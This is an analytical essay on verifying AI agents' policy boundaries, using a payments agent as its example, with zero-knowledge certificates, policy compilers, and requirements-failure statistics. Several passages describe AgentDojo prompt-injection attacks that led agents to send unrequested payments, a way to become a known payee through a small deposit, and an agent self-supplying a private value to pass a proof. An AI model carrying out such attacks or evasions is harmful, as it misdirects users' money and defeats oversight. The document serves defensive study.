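This works because no score can be negative. The sum of two scores is zero only if both are zero, and their product is zero only if at least one is. Without the squares, "x = 3 and y = 5" would become (x − 3) + (y − 5), which is also zero when x and y are both 4.

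Suppose that the account's history contains two payees, the electrician with number 17 and a water company with number 42. The boundary requires the payee p to be 17 or 42, and the amount a to be at most 500 euros. Its score is:

B(p, a) = (p − 17)² · (p − 42)² + r(a)

where r(a) is 0 if a ≤ 500 and 1 otherwise. Some examples:

- 480 euros to payee 42: 25² · 0² + 0 = 0, so the payment is valid.
- 480 euros to payee 43, a stranger: 26² · 1² + 0 = 676, so it is invalid.
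- 5,000 euros to payee 42: 25² · 0² + 1 = 1, so it is also invalid.

The size of a non-zero score has no meaning, so paying the stranger is not 676 times worse than overpaying the water company just because its score is 676 times as high. The score depends only on payee and amount, so the 480-euro payment scores 0 whether the account holder owes the money or paid the same bill last week. The electrician's duplicate invoice, 450 euros to payee 17, scores 0 for the same reason.

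In Gabbay's scheme, the agent attaches a certificate to each proposed action. The certificate identifies the policy, the action, the public data and the approved settings of the proof system, and it contains a short proof of a statement of this form:

there is some w such that R(public data, w) = 0

Here R is the policy in its arithmetic form, applied to the proposed action, and w is private data that the verifier never sees. The bank would check the proof without rerunning the agent or trusting the company, and would refuse the payment if the check failed. Gabbay reports no proving times and leaves benchmarks to future work. He states that a certificate does not show that the policy was wisely chosen or that the compiler used to turn it into arithmetic is free of bugs.

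Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) describe a similar prototype in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*. They have an agent prove that it holds a certain secret key, that its plan matches a published hash, and that the plan and its private attributes satisfy a policy. They stress that a proof of authorisation doesn't show that the system then executes the authorised request. Circumstances can also change between the proof and the execution. If the agent obtains its proof for a bill payment at nine o'clock and the account holder pays the bill by hand at five past, the proof is still correct when the agent pays the bill again.

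*Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (Gopalakrishna, 2026) focuses on simple limits. The prover publishes a commitment to the amount, which fixes the number without revealing it. This kind of commitment lets a verifier subtract the hidden amount from the public limit to get a commitment to the remainder. The prover then shows that both the amount and the remainder lie between zero and some large number. If the limit is 500 euros, a payment of 480 leaves a remainder of 20. A payment of 5,000 would leave −4,500, which is outside the range, so the prover can't produce a valid proof.

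*The Aegis Protocol* (Adapala and Alugubelly, 2025), an earlier proposal for proving that agents comply with policies, gives a much longer proving time than either prototype, but that figure comes from a simulation.

| System | What it proves | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopalakrishna | A hidden amount is within a limit | 6.2 ms | 1.0 ms | 608 bytes |
| Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández | A hidden plan satisfies a fixed policy | 352 ms | 309 ms | 805 bytes |
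| Adapala and Alugubelly | An action complies with a policy | 2.79 s (simulated) | not reported | not reported |

These figures aren't directly comparable. Gopalakrishna's benchmark times a single range statement, and a limit needs two, so the full check may take somewhat longer. The second row includes software startup time. The simulated figure reflects an assumption, since Adapala and Alugubelly drew their proving times from a distribution they had set to have about that median.

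Proofs about a few numbers are fast enough for a payments agent, but proofs about a model's reasoning are too slow. Gopalakrishna cites about 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had computed its output correctly, and notes that rules requiring judgement are hard to express as arithmetic. Compliance with limits and lists of payees is easy to prove, which gives people a reason to write boundaries in those terms even when the requirement is about something else.

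### Where the values come from

The gate had no data on whether a payment was owed, but a certificate can use private data, so we could add "owed" as a variable. Let o be 1 if the account holder owes the money and 0 if not, and add (o − 1)² to the score. Any payment with o = 0 then scores at least 1, which appears to supply the missing clause.

But someone has to supply o. If o is part of the agent's private data, the certificate shows only that some value of o brings the total to zero. Setting o to 1 always does this, so the agent can get a valid certificate for the duplicate invoice too. The clause has no effect until something outside the proof fixes the value of o.

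A proof about a committed value does not show that the value matches the one in the system of record, the database that holds the official figure. Gopalakrishna calls this the problem of source integrity. In the paper's case study, a trading agent proves that a client's order is within a 10-million-dollar limit without revealing that it is for 7.35 million. An agent with an order for 12.5 million can't prove that 12.5 million is within the limit. But unless something ties the commitment to the order, the agent could commit to 7.35 million instead, and the proof would pass.

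The preferred remedy is to run the prover next to the database and have the database sign the commitment. Another is to combine the proof with hardware attestation. In Gopalakrishna's design, the attestation contains a hash that covers the commitment, and the proof depends on a hash of the attestation, so an attacker can't pair either one with a substitute for the other. The design ran in tests, but with a mock attestation authority instead of real hardware. Even with real hardware, attestation would show which program read the value, but not what data the program was given. An enclave receives its data through the surrounding machine, so it would need a connection that is encrypted from the enclave to the database.

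Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, prove that a verifier cannot always check a claim without learning the private data if the claim depends on an outside source, such as a physician's judgement or a laboratory test. This is true even if the verifier may take much longer than the original computation.

The argument is easiest to follow with a drug company that claims to have a secret molecule that passes every test. Suppose a table has a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test, with the results filled in at random. A cheating company that has no such molecule picks a row at random and behaves exactly as an honest company would if that row were all passes. The verifier can detect the difference only by looking up that row, which requires knowing the molecule it belongs to. A protocol that reliably catches the cheating company must therefore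 reveal an honest company's molecule. The theorem rules out a private method that works for every such claim, but many particular claims may still have private proofs.

The impossibility no longer holds if the source signs its answers. The company can then prove that it holds signed results showing that its molecule passed, without revealing the molecule to the verifier. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every computation of this kind under a standard cryptographic assumption. This requires trusting the signer, who sees the questions and must sign only genuine answers.

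For the payments agent, then, someone would have to sign that a bill is owed. The electrician can sign his invoices, but he would sign the June copy as readily as the original. The bank can sign a statement that it paid him 450 euros in March, which would help catch this duplicate but not a first bill for work he never did. The account holder could sign for each debt. That would bring the boundary very close to the requirement, but the account holder would have to look at every bill, which is the task they rented the agent to do.

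### What an outsider gains

The evidence is still useful to the account holder and the bank. Without it, a wrong payment could mean that the company switched the gate off, edited the log or gave the agent an extra tool, and the account holder would have only the company's word that it didn't. Good evidence makes such explanations much less likely, provided that the hardware and the cryptographic software are sound (even verified cryptographic libraries have had errors). In a dispute over the June invoice, the two sides could then discuss whether the boundary should have allowed the payment instead of arguing about whose records to believe.

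The bank can also refuse any payment that lacks a valid certificate, so it no longer has to rely on the company's gate to stop a 5,000-euro payment to a stranger. As with the Airlock, this works only if the agent has no other way to pay.

The other gain is privacy. A bank's risk department can learn that an order is within its limit without learning the amount. Gopalakrishna connects this to the European rule that organisations should process no more personal data than they need. Developers can also show that a guardrail ran without publishing their agents. This is a substantial improvement when the alternative is to share everything or take a stranger's word.

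But hiding the data can also hide the mistake. An auditor who reads the account statement may notice two payments of 450 euros to the same electrician and ask about the second, but one who sees only two valid certificates, with payee and amount concealed, has no reason to. Gopalakrishna's audit log is designed to contain commitments and results but no amounts.

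## How a declared boundary can be wrong

An account holder can't learn from a proof or certificate of compliance that the boundary lets a duplicate invoice through or blocks payment to an honest plumber. People have to find such mistakes in other ways, and it helps to know what to look for. Counts of these mistakes in agents' rules are recent, and they cover some kinds much better than others.

### Eight kinds of error

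Let A be the set of payments the boundary allows and P the set of payments that meet the requirement. Gap actions, like the duplicate invoice, are in A but not in P. Needless blocks, like the plumber's bill, are in P but not in A.

| Error | What is wrong | Payments example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too loose | A limit measures the right thing but is too generous | The account holder agreed to donations of up to 50 euros, but the boundary allows 500 | Gap actions |
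| Too tight | A limit measures the right thing but is too strict | A genuine water bill comes to 520 euros | Needless blocks |
| Measurable stand-in | The rule tests something a gate can read instead of what people mean | "Paid before" stands in for "owed" | Both |
| Missing clause | No rule covers something people need | Nothing forbids paying the same invoice twice | Gap actions |
| False domain assumption | The rule relies on something untrue about the world | The list of known payees should hold only people the account holder chose to pay, but the software adds anyone who has sent the account money | Either |
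| Mistranslation | The formal rule differs from the prose | The policy sets a limit of 500 euros, but the program reads it as 500 cents | Either |
| Harmless steps, harmful whole | The rules judge each action separately | The account holder owes the electrician 900 euros, and the agent pays 450 three times | Gap actions |
| Overtaken by change | The rule was right when someone wrote it | After a move, the old landlord is still a known payee and the new one isn't | Either |

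These kinds of error overlap. The specification allows the duplicate invoice both because "paid before" is a poor substitute for "owed" and because no clause forbids paying an invoice twice. A repair could start with either problem.

A missing clause can produce only gap actions. The agent has to satisfy every clause, so leaving one out can enlarge A but never shrink it. A missing exception can only shrink A. If the account holder forgot to exempt emergency repairs from the rule about known payees, the gate would block an urgent payment to a new plumber.

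Mistranslation is the only error in the table that requires two versions of the boundary, one in prose and one in formal rules. The other seven can occur in a policy written in plain English, and a perfect translation would reproduce them in the gate. Most of the published figures concern translation.

### From a policy document to a gate

The most detailed count comes from Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, who built a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gate and recorded what went wrong on the way. They tested it on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The compiler has four passes:

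1. **Parse** splits the document into clauses and records where each came from.
2. **Extract** asks a language model to turn the clauses into candidate rules. The model picks a condition from a fixed list that people prepared beforehand and names the tools that the gate should block under that condition. It goes through the policy five times, because its answers vary.
3. **Resolve** checks each candidate against the tools' published descriptions, repairs or rejects the faulty ones, and keeps those that most of the five attempts agree on. It uses no language model and no theorem prover.
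4. **Materialize** writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it.

Only the second pass uses a language model, Gemma 4, an open-weight model with 26 billion parameters. An earlier version let the model phrase rules freely, and in one domain some of the rules blocked exactly what the policy allowed. That error disappeared once the model could only complete the phrase "block when".

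Resolve found structural defects, meaning that a rule named real tools but could not work properly, in 36.7 per cent of the airline candidates and 13.2 per cent of the retail ones:

| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the very tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the user's confirmation for mere lookups | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
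| Only a tool that doesn't exist could satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

The retail policy, for instance, requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past its first step. Resolve removed those two tools from the rule and kept the rest.

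The percentages are based on candidates, and five passes over the same document produce many near-copies, so one misunderstanding can be counted several times. After merging, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. A separate experiment gives a better idea of what effect the defects would have had in use. Yu and colleagues took a fresh batch of candidates and switched off all the checks. In the resulting set, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could never work.

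Nearly all of these defects block legitimate work, so somebody would soon notice them. But a similar mistake can let attacks through. The researchers also tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. In its Slack tests, some compiled rules checked a "recipient" argument on tools that don't have one. These rules never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded by getting past them.

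After an automatic repair replaced the condition with a broader one, no attack succeeded. But the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1 to 14.3 per cent, because work on Slack often involves writing to people or opening links that the user never named. The repair removed the gap actions but also blocked many actions needlessly, and few companies would keep an assistant that did this.

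### A rule that works and is wrong

A rule can pass every structural check and still forbid the wrong thing. While developing the compiler, Yu and colleagues ran it on a telecom policy that required agents to "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one.

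The researchers caught this by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent had worked through the telecom tasks without a gate. The benchmark had scored the results. Because the gate is deterministic, a program can work out which recorded calls the rules would have refused. If a rule refuses nearly all uses of a tool in successful runs, something is probably wrong with it. The telecom rule refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The same condition also guarded the tool that reactivates a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. The researchers therefore treat each pairing of a rule and a tool separately, since discarding the whole rule would have removed a useful restriction.

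The mistake would have been serious, because 49 of the 96 successful runs included a payment request. The replay takes almost no effort, since it needs no new tests and no language model.

A refusal during the replay isn't always a mistake, because a successful run can contain a call that the policy forbids. The alarm threshold was set at 90 per cent rather than 100 because the telecom rule had refused 47 of 49 calls. No airline or retail rule reached that threshold, so the method has caught only the error that inspired it. It also detects only excessive refusals, so it would miss a rule that lets everything through.

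Milder cases of excessive refusal can also go undetected. The airline policy contains the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but another clause lets customers change their cabin while keeping the same flights. The compiled rule blocked both kinds of change. When the researchers audited refusals, they found four that blocked changes the policy allowed. All four came from this rule, which the replay had not flagged.

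The researchers' own hand-written rule for basic economy contained the same mistake, so writing rules by hand does not guarantee that they are correct, just as checking them by hand did not for Soteria. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates for the same airline benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the gates raised task success from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. Almost all of the gain came from one gate, which checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation. All 161 of its blocks were justified, a precision of 100 per cent. Another gate had a precision of 5 per cent.

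### What the finished rules let through

With the repaired rules in place, the agent broke the policy far less often. Yu and colleagues measured this with separate hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for the shop, because checking the gate against its own rules would have proved nothing. Among calls that changed data, the share that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the shop. The airline agent also made far fewer such calls, 116 instead of 353, yet its success rate rose from 39.2 to 47.6 per cent. The improvement could be chance on single attempts, but it was statistically significant when the agent had to succeed two, three or four times running.

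The retail violation rate was originally measured at 3.3 per cent. An audit then found that the hand-written rules used to measure it had omitted two clauses, one about where refunds may go and one about exchanging an item for itself. Adding them raised the rate to 6.9 per cent, although the agent's behaviour hadn't changed. The compiler had missed the same two clauses, which account for 21 of the 40 remaining violations. Without the audit, the gate and the hand-written rules would have continued to agree on these cases. The compiler may have missed other clauses too, since it drew candidate rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy.

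AgentDojo's banking tests come closest to the payments agent. The benchmark has no written policy, so the researchers wrote one, and the compiler turned it into three rules. Money may go only to someone the account holder has named or who already appears in the transaction history. A new password must come from the account holder. The agent may make only changes that the account holder has asked for in their own messages.

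With the gate, none of 288 attacks succeeded, compared with 46.5 per cent without it, and the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of the 288 cases the agent made an injected payment to a known payee. The hidden instructions called for a transfer whose details included the bank account number of someone the user had recently had dinner with. The agent mistakenly sent the money to the dinner companion, or in one case to another known payee. The eight payments totalled 710 dollars. When Llama 3.3 70B ran the agent instead, the same thing happened in 11 of 140 cases, and the payments totalled 41,250 dollars. Of that, 40,000 dollars went out in four equal payments during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

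Yu and colleagues say that the policy permits these payments. Its clause about recipients does, and that clause has the same weakness as the account holder's boundary. But the policy also forbids changes that the account holder didn't ask for, and nobody had asked for these payments. The gate missed this because the program that evaluates its rules counts any payment to a known payee as requested. So the written policy seems better than the rules here, and the fault is in using a known payee as a measurable stand-in for a request. Yu and colleagues suggest tying each payment to a request for that particular payment, but they haven't tried this.

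They also describe how an attacker could exploit the clause about recipients. By sending the account a small unsolicited payment, the attacker would appear in the transaction history and so become a known payee. Their tests couldn't include this attack, because AgentDojo's attacks can only edit text in existing records.

Two cases from AgentDojo's travel tests show the difference between an error in translating a policy into a rule and an error in the policy itself. In one, an attack got the agent to create a calendar event. The policy allowed only events whose title and participants the user had requested, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change. Another run of the compiler on the same policy produced a rule that would have blocked the event. In the other case, the agent emailed the user's passport and credit card numbers to an address that the user had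 named for a different purpose. The rule matched the policy, but the policy was wrong because it forbade sending such details only to addresses that the user hadn't named.

### How accurately models translate

People discussing formal rules for agents often cite a more pessimistic result from Dantas and colleagues. They report that on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) were semantically correct, meaning that they described the intended problem. PDDL is used to describe a starting situation and a goal in a form that planning software can solve.

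The figures are two models' scores from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o got 24.8 per cent of the problems right without special training, and Gemma 2 27B got 34.2 per cent right after the researchers trained it on the task. The problems come from three toy worlds in which robots stack blocks, carry balls between rooms or paint floor tiles.

The same goal can be written in PDDL in many ways, so comparing texts would be unfair. The benchmark instead converts the model's version and the reference version of each problem into graphs of objects and facts, and adds any facts that the goal implies. It then looks for a one-to-one matching between the two graphs' objects that preserves everything else. GPT-4o did badly on this test, although 96.1 per cent of its files were well formed and planning software could solve 94.4 per cent. Roughly 70 per cent of its translations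 were solvable but described the wrong problem. Some of these errors were shallow. For example, the models often declared types of object, as other PDDL files do, although the toy worlds in the benchmark had none. Scores rose considerably when the researchers ignored this.

Newer models do much better:

| Study | Model | Task | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Planetarium | 24.8% |
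| Zuo and colleagues | Gemma 2 27B, trained on the task | Planetarium | 34.2% |
| Vaccarino and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Planetarium, 300 problems | 58.0% |
| Vaccarino and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Planetarium, 300 problems | 61.2% |
| Vaccarino and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planetarium, 300 problems | 79.7% |
| Balyo and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Video game testers' goals | 96% |

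Sonnet's score understates its performance. Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, noticed that models did surprisingly badly on floor-tile problems and read through the failures. In 58 of the 300 problems, two faults in the software that generated the English text had made it contradict the reference answer, so nobody could have answered them correctly. Sonnet got 239 of the other 242 right. The same faults affect half of all the floor-tile problems, so they probably lowered the 2024 scores too.

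The game testers' goals are a useful complement because real people wrote them informally. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) found that all six models tested scored above 92 per cent. It attributes the occasional failures to ambiguous language and to things the formal model of the game couldn't represent.

The 24.8 per cent figure therefore doesn't represent what models can do today, but progress is uneven. Vaccarino and colleagues tested Sonnet on two collections of scheduling and optimisation problems, which require a different formal language. Its first attempts led to the right answer only 40.4 per cent of the time on one collection and 61.6 per cent on the other.

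Asking a model to review the translation helps less than one might hope. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether translations were faithful and then checked 24 of its verdicts by hand. They agreed with 13, which is close to chance. The model had accepted 3 unfaithful translations and rejected 8 faithful ones. The sample was small and the model weak, but Vaccarino and colleagues found similar problems with four other models. When these models reviewed and rewrote their own translations, they introduced errors into 11.8 per cent of the correct ones. Replacing the model's own criticism with fixed checks, and adding a rule for accepting rewrites, cut this to 1.3 per cent. However, the checks are poor at detecting missing clauses, because a specification that omits a constraint usually still runs.

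### What better models can fix

The obvious objection is that all this is temporary. Models went from 24.8 per cent to nearly 99 per cent of the answerable problems in about two years, and Sonnet 4.6 is no longer among the strongest. On short and precise texts, translation errors may soon be rare. I take this to be right as far as it goes, though rare errors add up over a long policy. If each of 20 clauses independently had Sonnet's error rate of 3 in 242, the chance of at least one mistake would be

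1 − (239/242)²⁰ ≈ 0.22

or about one policy in five. Clauses of a company policy aren't block-stacking puzzles, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why a high score per item can coexist with many faulty boundaries.

Some direct evidence also comes from policies. When Yu and colleagues ran their compiler with a leading commercial model in place of Gemma, 6 of its 91 candidate rules read arguments that the corresponding tools didn't have. One finished rule would have blocked all 14 tools in the airline system because it required customers to authenticate, and the system has no tool for that. An even better model would presumably avoid such errors, and simple checks catch them anyway.

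A gate can enforce only conditions that someone has programmed it to evaluate, however skilled the translator is. The researchers wrote the first set of conditions for AgentDojo with banking in mind, and it couldn't express whether a user had mentioned a web link. The Slack rules compiled from that set let 18.1 per cent of attacks through, and people had to write new conditions before any model could use them.

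Sometimes the policy is too ambiguous to determine the right translation. The airline's agent must obtain "explicit user confirmation" before changing a booking, but the policy doesn't specify whether a customer who says yes to a list of three changes has confirmed all three or whether the agent must ask before each one. The ungated agent violated the policy in 66.3 per cent of its data-changing calls on the stricter reading and 36.8 per cent on the looser one. A good model could improve on this by flagging the ambiguity, but somebody at the airline would still have to choose a reading.

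Even a perfect translator reproduces the errors in its source, as happened with the travel policy's bad clause. Given the account holder's boundary, a model with knowledge of how people pay bills might flag that a payment to a known payee isn't necessarily owed. That would go beyond translation, and the model would need information about what the account holder had agreed to.

It is much less clear how often written policies contain such errors. Studies of agents' rules mostly take the policy as given and measure departures from it, so a clause the airline should never have written counts as correct whenever the gate enforces it.

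## How many failures begin in the specification

AI agents have not been deployed long enough for anyone to know how often a bad policy leads to serious harm. Software in aircraft, spacecraft and factories has a longer record, and people who study it often conclude that most serious software failures begin in the requirements. If they are right, proving that a system follows its specification would not prevent most serious failures.

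Published figures for the share of failures that begin in the specification range from 8 per cent to "over 90". Johnson and Holloway collected several of these figures in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering* and doubted that they support the conclusions people draw from them. Many of these doubts are justified, but a more modest claim still holds.

### Incidents in factories and plants

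One much-cited count of accidents comes from HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a guide by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's regulator of workplace safety. Its analysis of incidents dates from the first edition of 1995. It covers 34 failures of control systems, which led to a fatal crushing, an amputation, several gas releases and a listing drilling rig, among other things. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004) gives the share of incidents with each primary cause. The counts in the last column are the whole numbers that fit those shares:

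| Primary cause | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

Johnson and Holloway attribute a different split to the same guide: 40 per cent requirements, 26 per cent hardware failures, 17 per cent system use, 11 per cent software bugs and 6 per cent maintenance. Rounding can't explain the difference, since 13 incidents out of 34 would be 38 per cent and 14 would be 41. The categories also differ, since FMLink's list follows the stages of a project and has no entry for hardware. Johnson and Holloway's percentages would fit 35 incidents, so they may come from another data set. I would use 44 per cent.

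Even if the 34 incidents were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 29 and 61 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, because HSE wanted case studies showing that people could have prevented obvious defects. The incidents are also failures of control systems in general, and some may have involved no software fault.

Still, as a rough estimate from the table, a proof about the control program could have helped with the 5 failures of design and implementation and perhaps with some of the 7 that followed later changes. That is at most 12 of the 34 failures, fewer than the 15 that HSE attributed to specification.

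### Errors that testers caught

Most other counts are of defects rather than accidents. Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, examined errors found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She classified 87 errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as safety-related because their effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

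Lutz traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake behind it, then to the weakness in the process that made the mistake likely. In 52 per cent of the safety-related faults on Voyager and 47 per cent on Galileo, the software did something other than what its functional requirements demanded. Other faults included missing operations and wrong limits. The main human mistake behind all of these was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. Faults at the interfaces between components came mostly from poor communication between teams.

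This supports the view that requirements cause trouble, but it groups requirements that programmers misread with requirements that nobody wrote down. A proof attempt would expose only the misreadings. Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. A conformance check might have caught many of the rest.

Lutz's study may also be the source of the largest figure in circulation, that requirements errors account for over 90 per cent of failures in safety-critical systems. Johnson and Holloway quote it from Peter Ladkin's 1998 analysis of the explosion of the Ariane 5 rocket. Ladkin credited "a JPL study that has become folklore", and added a second source with the words "I believe". JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where Lutz worked. The figure is unreliable whichever JPL study he meant. If it was hers, "failures"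 is the wrong word, because testers caught these errors before they could cause an accident. If it was another, its sample and definitions are unknown.

The shares are much lower in bug reports from ordinary development. According to Johnson and Holloway, Vinter classified more than 1,000 reports from seven embedded real-time projects and attributed 24 per cent to requirements. Beizer had earlier classified more than 16,000 reports from large software projects funded by the US government and attributed only 8 per cent to requirements.

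Johnson and Holloway doubt that the government's contractors were so much better at requirements. They suggest that the difference comes from the classifications, since Beizer had several dozen categories and Vinter only nine. With few categories, an analyst may put a bug under "requirements" that would otherwise have gone somewhere more specific. This explanation is plausible, but Johnson and Holloway don't test it by sorting the same reports both ways, so the projects may really have differed.

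Vinter's figures become more useful when broken down further:

| Kind of requirements problem | Share of requirements problems | Share of all bug reports |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | 48% | 11.5% |
| Changed requirement | 27% | 6.5% |
| Missing constraint | 19% | 4.6% |
| Other | 6% | 1.4% |

Missing constraints are the clearest example of a mistake that no proof of conformance can reveal, and they account for fewer than one in twenty reports. Misunderstandings are harder to classify. Usually people disagreed about how to interpret a requirement. Writing it as a formula would have forced them to choose one interpretation, but they might have chosen the wrong one.

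### Five years of requirements at Bosch

None of these counts measures how many mistakes a careful team makes in its requirements, or how many it finds in time. *Requirements Defects over a Project Lifetime*, by Langenfeld, Post and Podelski, offers some evidence from a Bosch project in which a team of about 50 people developed a voltage converter for hybrid cars. Over four and a half years, the team filed 588 reports of defects in the system requirements, which numbered about 2,000 by the end.

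The study counted only defects in the requirements, so it can't show what causes software failures in general, though people sometimes cite such numbers for that purpose. It does offer evidence about what reviewers miss. Reviews of the requirements caught 509 defects, or 87 per cent of all those ever found, and the other 79 were found only in later phases.

In 61 per cent of the reports, the requirement was incorrect or incomplete. Anyone who has written rules for an agent would recognise some of the causes. In seven cases, engineers entered a provisional value to run a test and then forgot to replace it. Another 34 defects came from forgotten special cases, such as a requirement about a cooling fan that was not limited to the versions with a fan.

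Seven defects that got past review had a wrong sign or comparison, such as "less than" instead of "greater than", and took an average of eight hours each to fix. The telecom rule that forbade payment requests exactly when a bill was overdue had the same kind of mistake. An inverted condition looks almost the same as a correct one, which may be why careful readers miss it.

Langenfeld and colleagues also checked whether two people would classify a defect the same way. On 16 randomly chosen reports, they agreed 75 per cent of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

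κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.57, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about 42 per cent of the time. These people worked on the project and could put questions to a requirements engineer. Analysts who reconstruct an accident from a report are unlikely to agree more closely.

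### An engine that lost its fuel

Johnson and Holloway's main example shows how much the cause assigned to a failure can depend on who investigates it. In October 2002, a Boeing 717 took off from Launceston, Australia. About three and a half minutes after the crew applied full power, fuel flow to the right engine fell to zero. They landed safely using the other engine.

An electronic controller had cut power to the engine's fuel valve, and a spring had then closed the valve. The controller had detected faults in both of its redundant channels. In channel A, some bits in a section of unused memory that should have contained only 1s had flipped to 0s, so the memory no longer matched its checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data. In channel B, solder had cracked at five resistors.

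An analyst could classify this failure in at least five ways:

- **Requirements:** the programmers made a wrong assumption about the conditions in which the memory would operate.
- **Design:** the choice of 1s or 0s for unused memory is a detail that engineers settle long after they have written the requirements.
- **Testing:** if an earlier requirement demanded resistance to flipped bits, someone should have checked the design against it.
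- **Hardware:** both channels used the same resistor package, so the same cycles of heating and cooling could damage both.
- **Maintenance:** intermittent faults didn't always trigger a warning, so mechanics might not learn of them.

The manufacturer changed the memory pattern, changed how the resistors were attached, and improved the warnings. The airline began to inspect fault codes more often. None of the recommendations directly addressed how engineers write requirements. Johnson and Holloway suggest that the investigators either missed an opportunity or sensibly accepted that requirements will never be perfect.

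About three weeks after the first incident, the left engine of the same aircraft lost power, and inspectors found cracked solder in both channels of its controller. Classifying the first incident as a "requirements" failure and changing only the memory pattern would have left that danger in place.

The wider objection is that hindsight makes a missing requirement easy to find. After an accident, it seems obvious that the engineers would have prevented it if they had thought of it, and therefore that they overlooked a requirement. Requirements also come first in most projects, so an analyst who keeps tracing causes backwards will usually reach them.

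Any failure can be blamed on the specification, because a requirement forbidding the harmful behaviour was either missing or not detailed enough. A payments gate that reads "500 euros" as "500 cents" has an ordinary bug, but an analyst could equally blame the lack of a requirement to check units. If every failure were classified this way, the share due to requirements would reach 100 per cent and would no longer distinguish specification failures from any other kind.

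Other classifications sort failures by different criteria, such as when the defect was introduced. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) cites a US Food and Drug Administration study of 3,140 medical device recalls. Faulty software caused 242 of them, and 192 of those involved defects introduced during maintenance. Such a defect may or may not begin in the specification, because a maintainer can introduce one by mistyping a line or by failing to notice that an old requirement no longer fits.

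### A question with a firmer answer

The terms "conformance" and "validity" reduce this freedom. They let us ask whether the system satisfied its specification as it stood before the accident, rather than whether better requirements might have prevented the accident. Hindsight can't change the answer if the specification was exact.

Leveson describes five losses in space from the 1990s that make a useful test. The last column is my reading of her accounts:

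| Loss | What went wrong | Could a check against the specification have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Guidance software reused from Ariane 4 received an unexpected value, and both computers shut down as designed | No |
| Mars Polar Lander | The software probably mistook a false signal from the landing legs for touchdown | No |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | A ground software file used English instead of metric units | Yes, if the specification stated the units |
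| Milstar satellite | An engineer entered a wrong constant for the rocket's guidance | Only with a record of the right constant |
| SOHO observatory | Staff made errors when changing ground procedures and when carrying them out | Perhaps some of the errors |

The Mars Polar Lander is the clearest case. Engineers knew that the leg sensors gave a brief false signal when the legs unfolded, and the software should have ignored it. But the software requirements didn't describe the signal, so the designers didn't account for it. Most likely, the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second. Even software proved to meet those written requirements could have failed this way.

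A conformance check clearly could not have caught two of the five losses, and the Milstar loss might be a third. The guidance program worked properly with the constant it received, so whether anything failed to conform depends on whether the constant is part of the program or part of its specification. Five famous disasters are not enough to estimate what percentage of failures begin in the specification, and Leveson traces most of the technical problems to complacency in the organisations.

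### From defects to accidents

A share of defects can't stand in for a share of accidents, because some defects are more likely than others to survive testing and do harm. Suppose that requirements defects make up a share s of all defects, and that each is k times as likely as any other defect to end in an accident. If every accident has one cause, the share of accidents that begin in requirements is:

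a = sk / (sk + 1 − s)

With Vinter's 24 per cent and k = 1, the share of accidents is also 24 per cent. It rises to the 44 per cent in HSE's analysis if k is about 2.5. With Beizer's 8 per cent, k would have to be about 9 for the share to reach 44 per cent. For the share to reach 90 per cent, k would have to be over 28 with Vinter's figure and over 100 with Beizer's.

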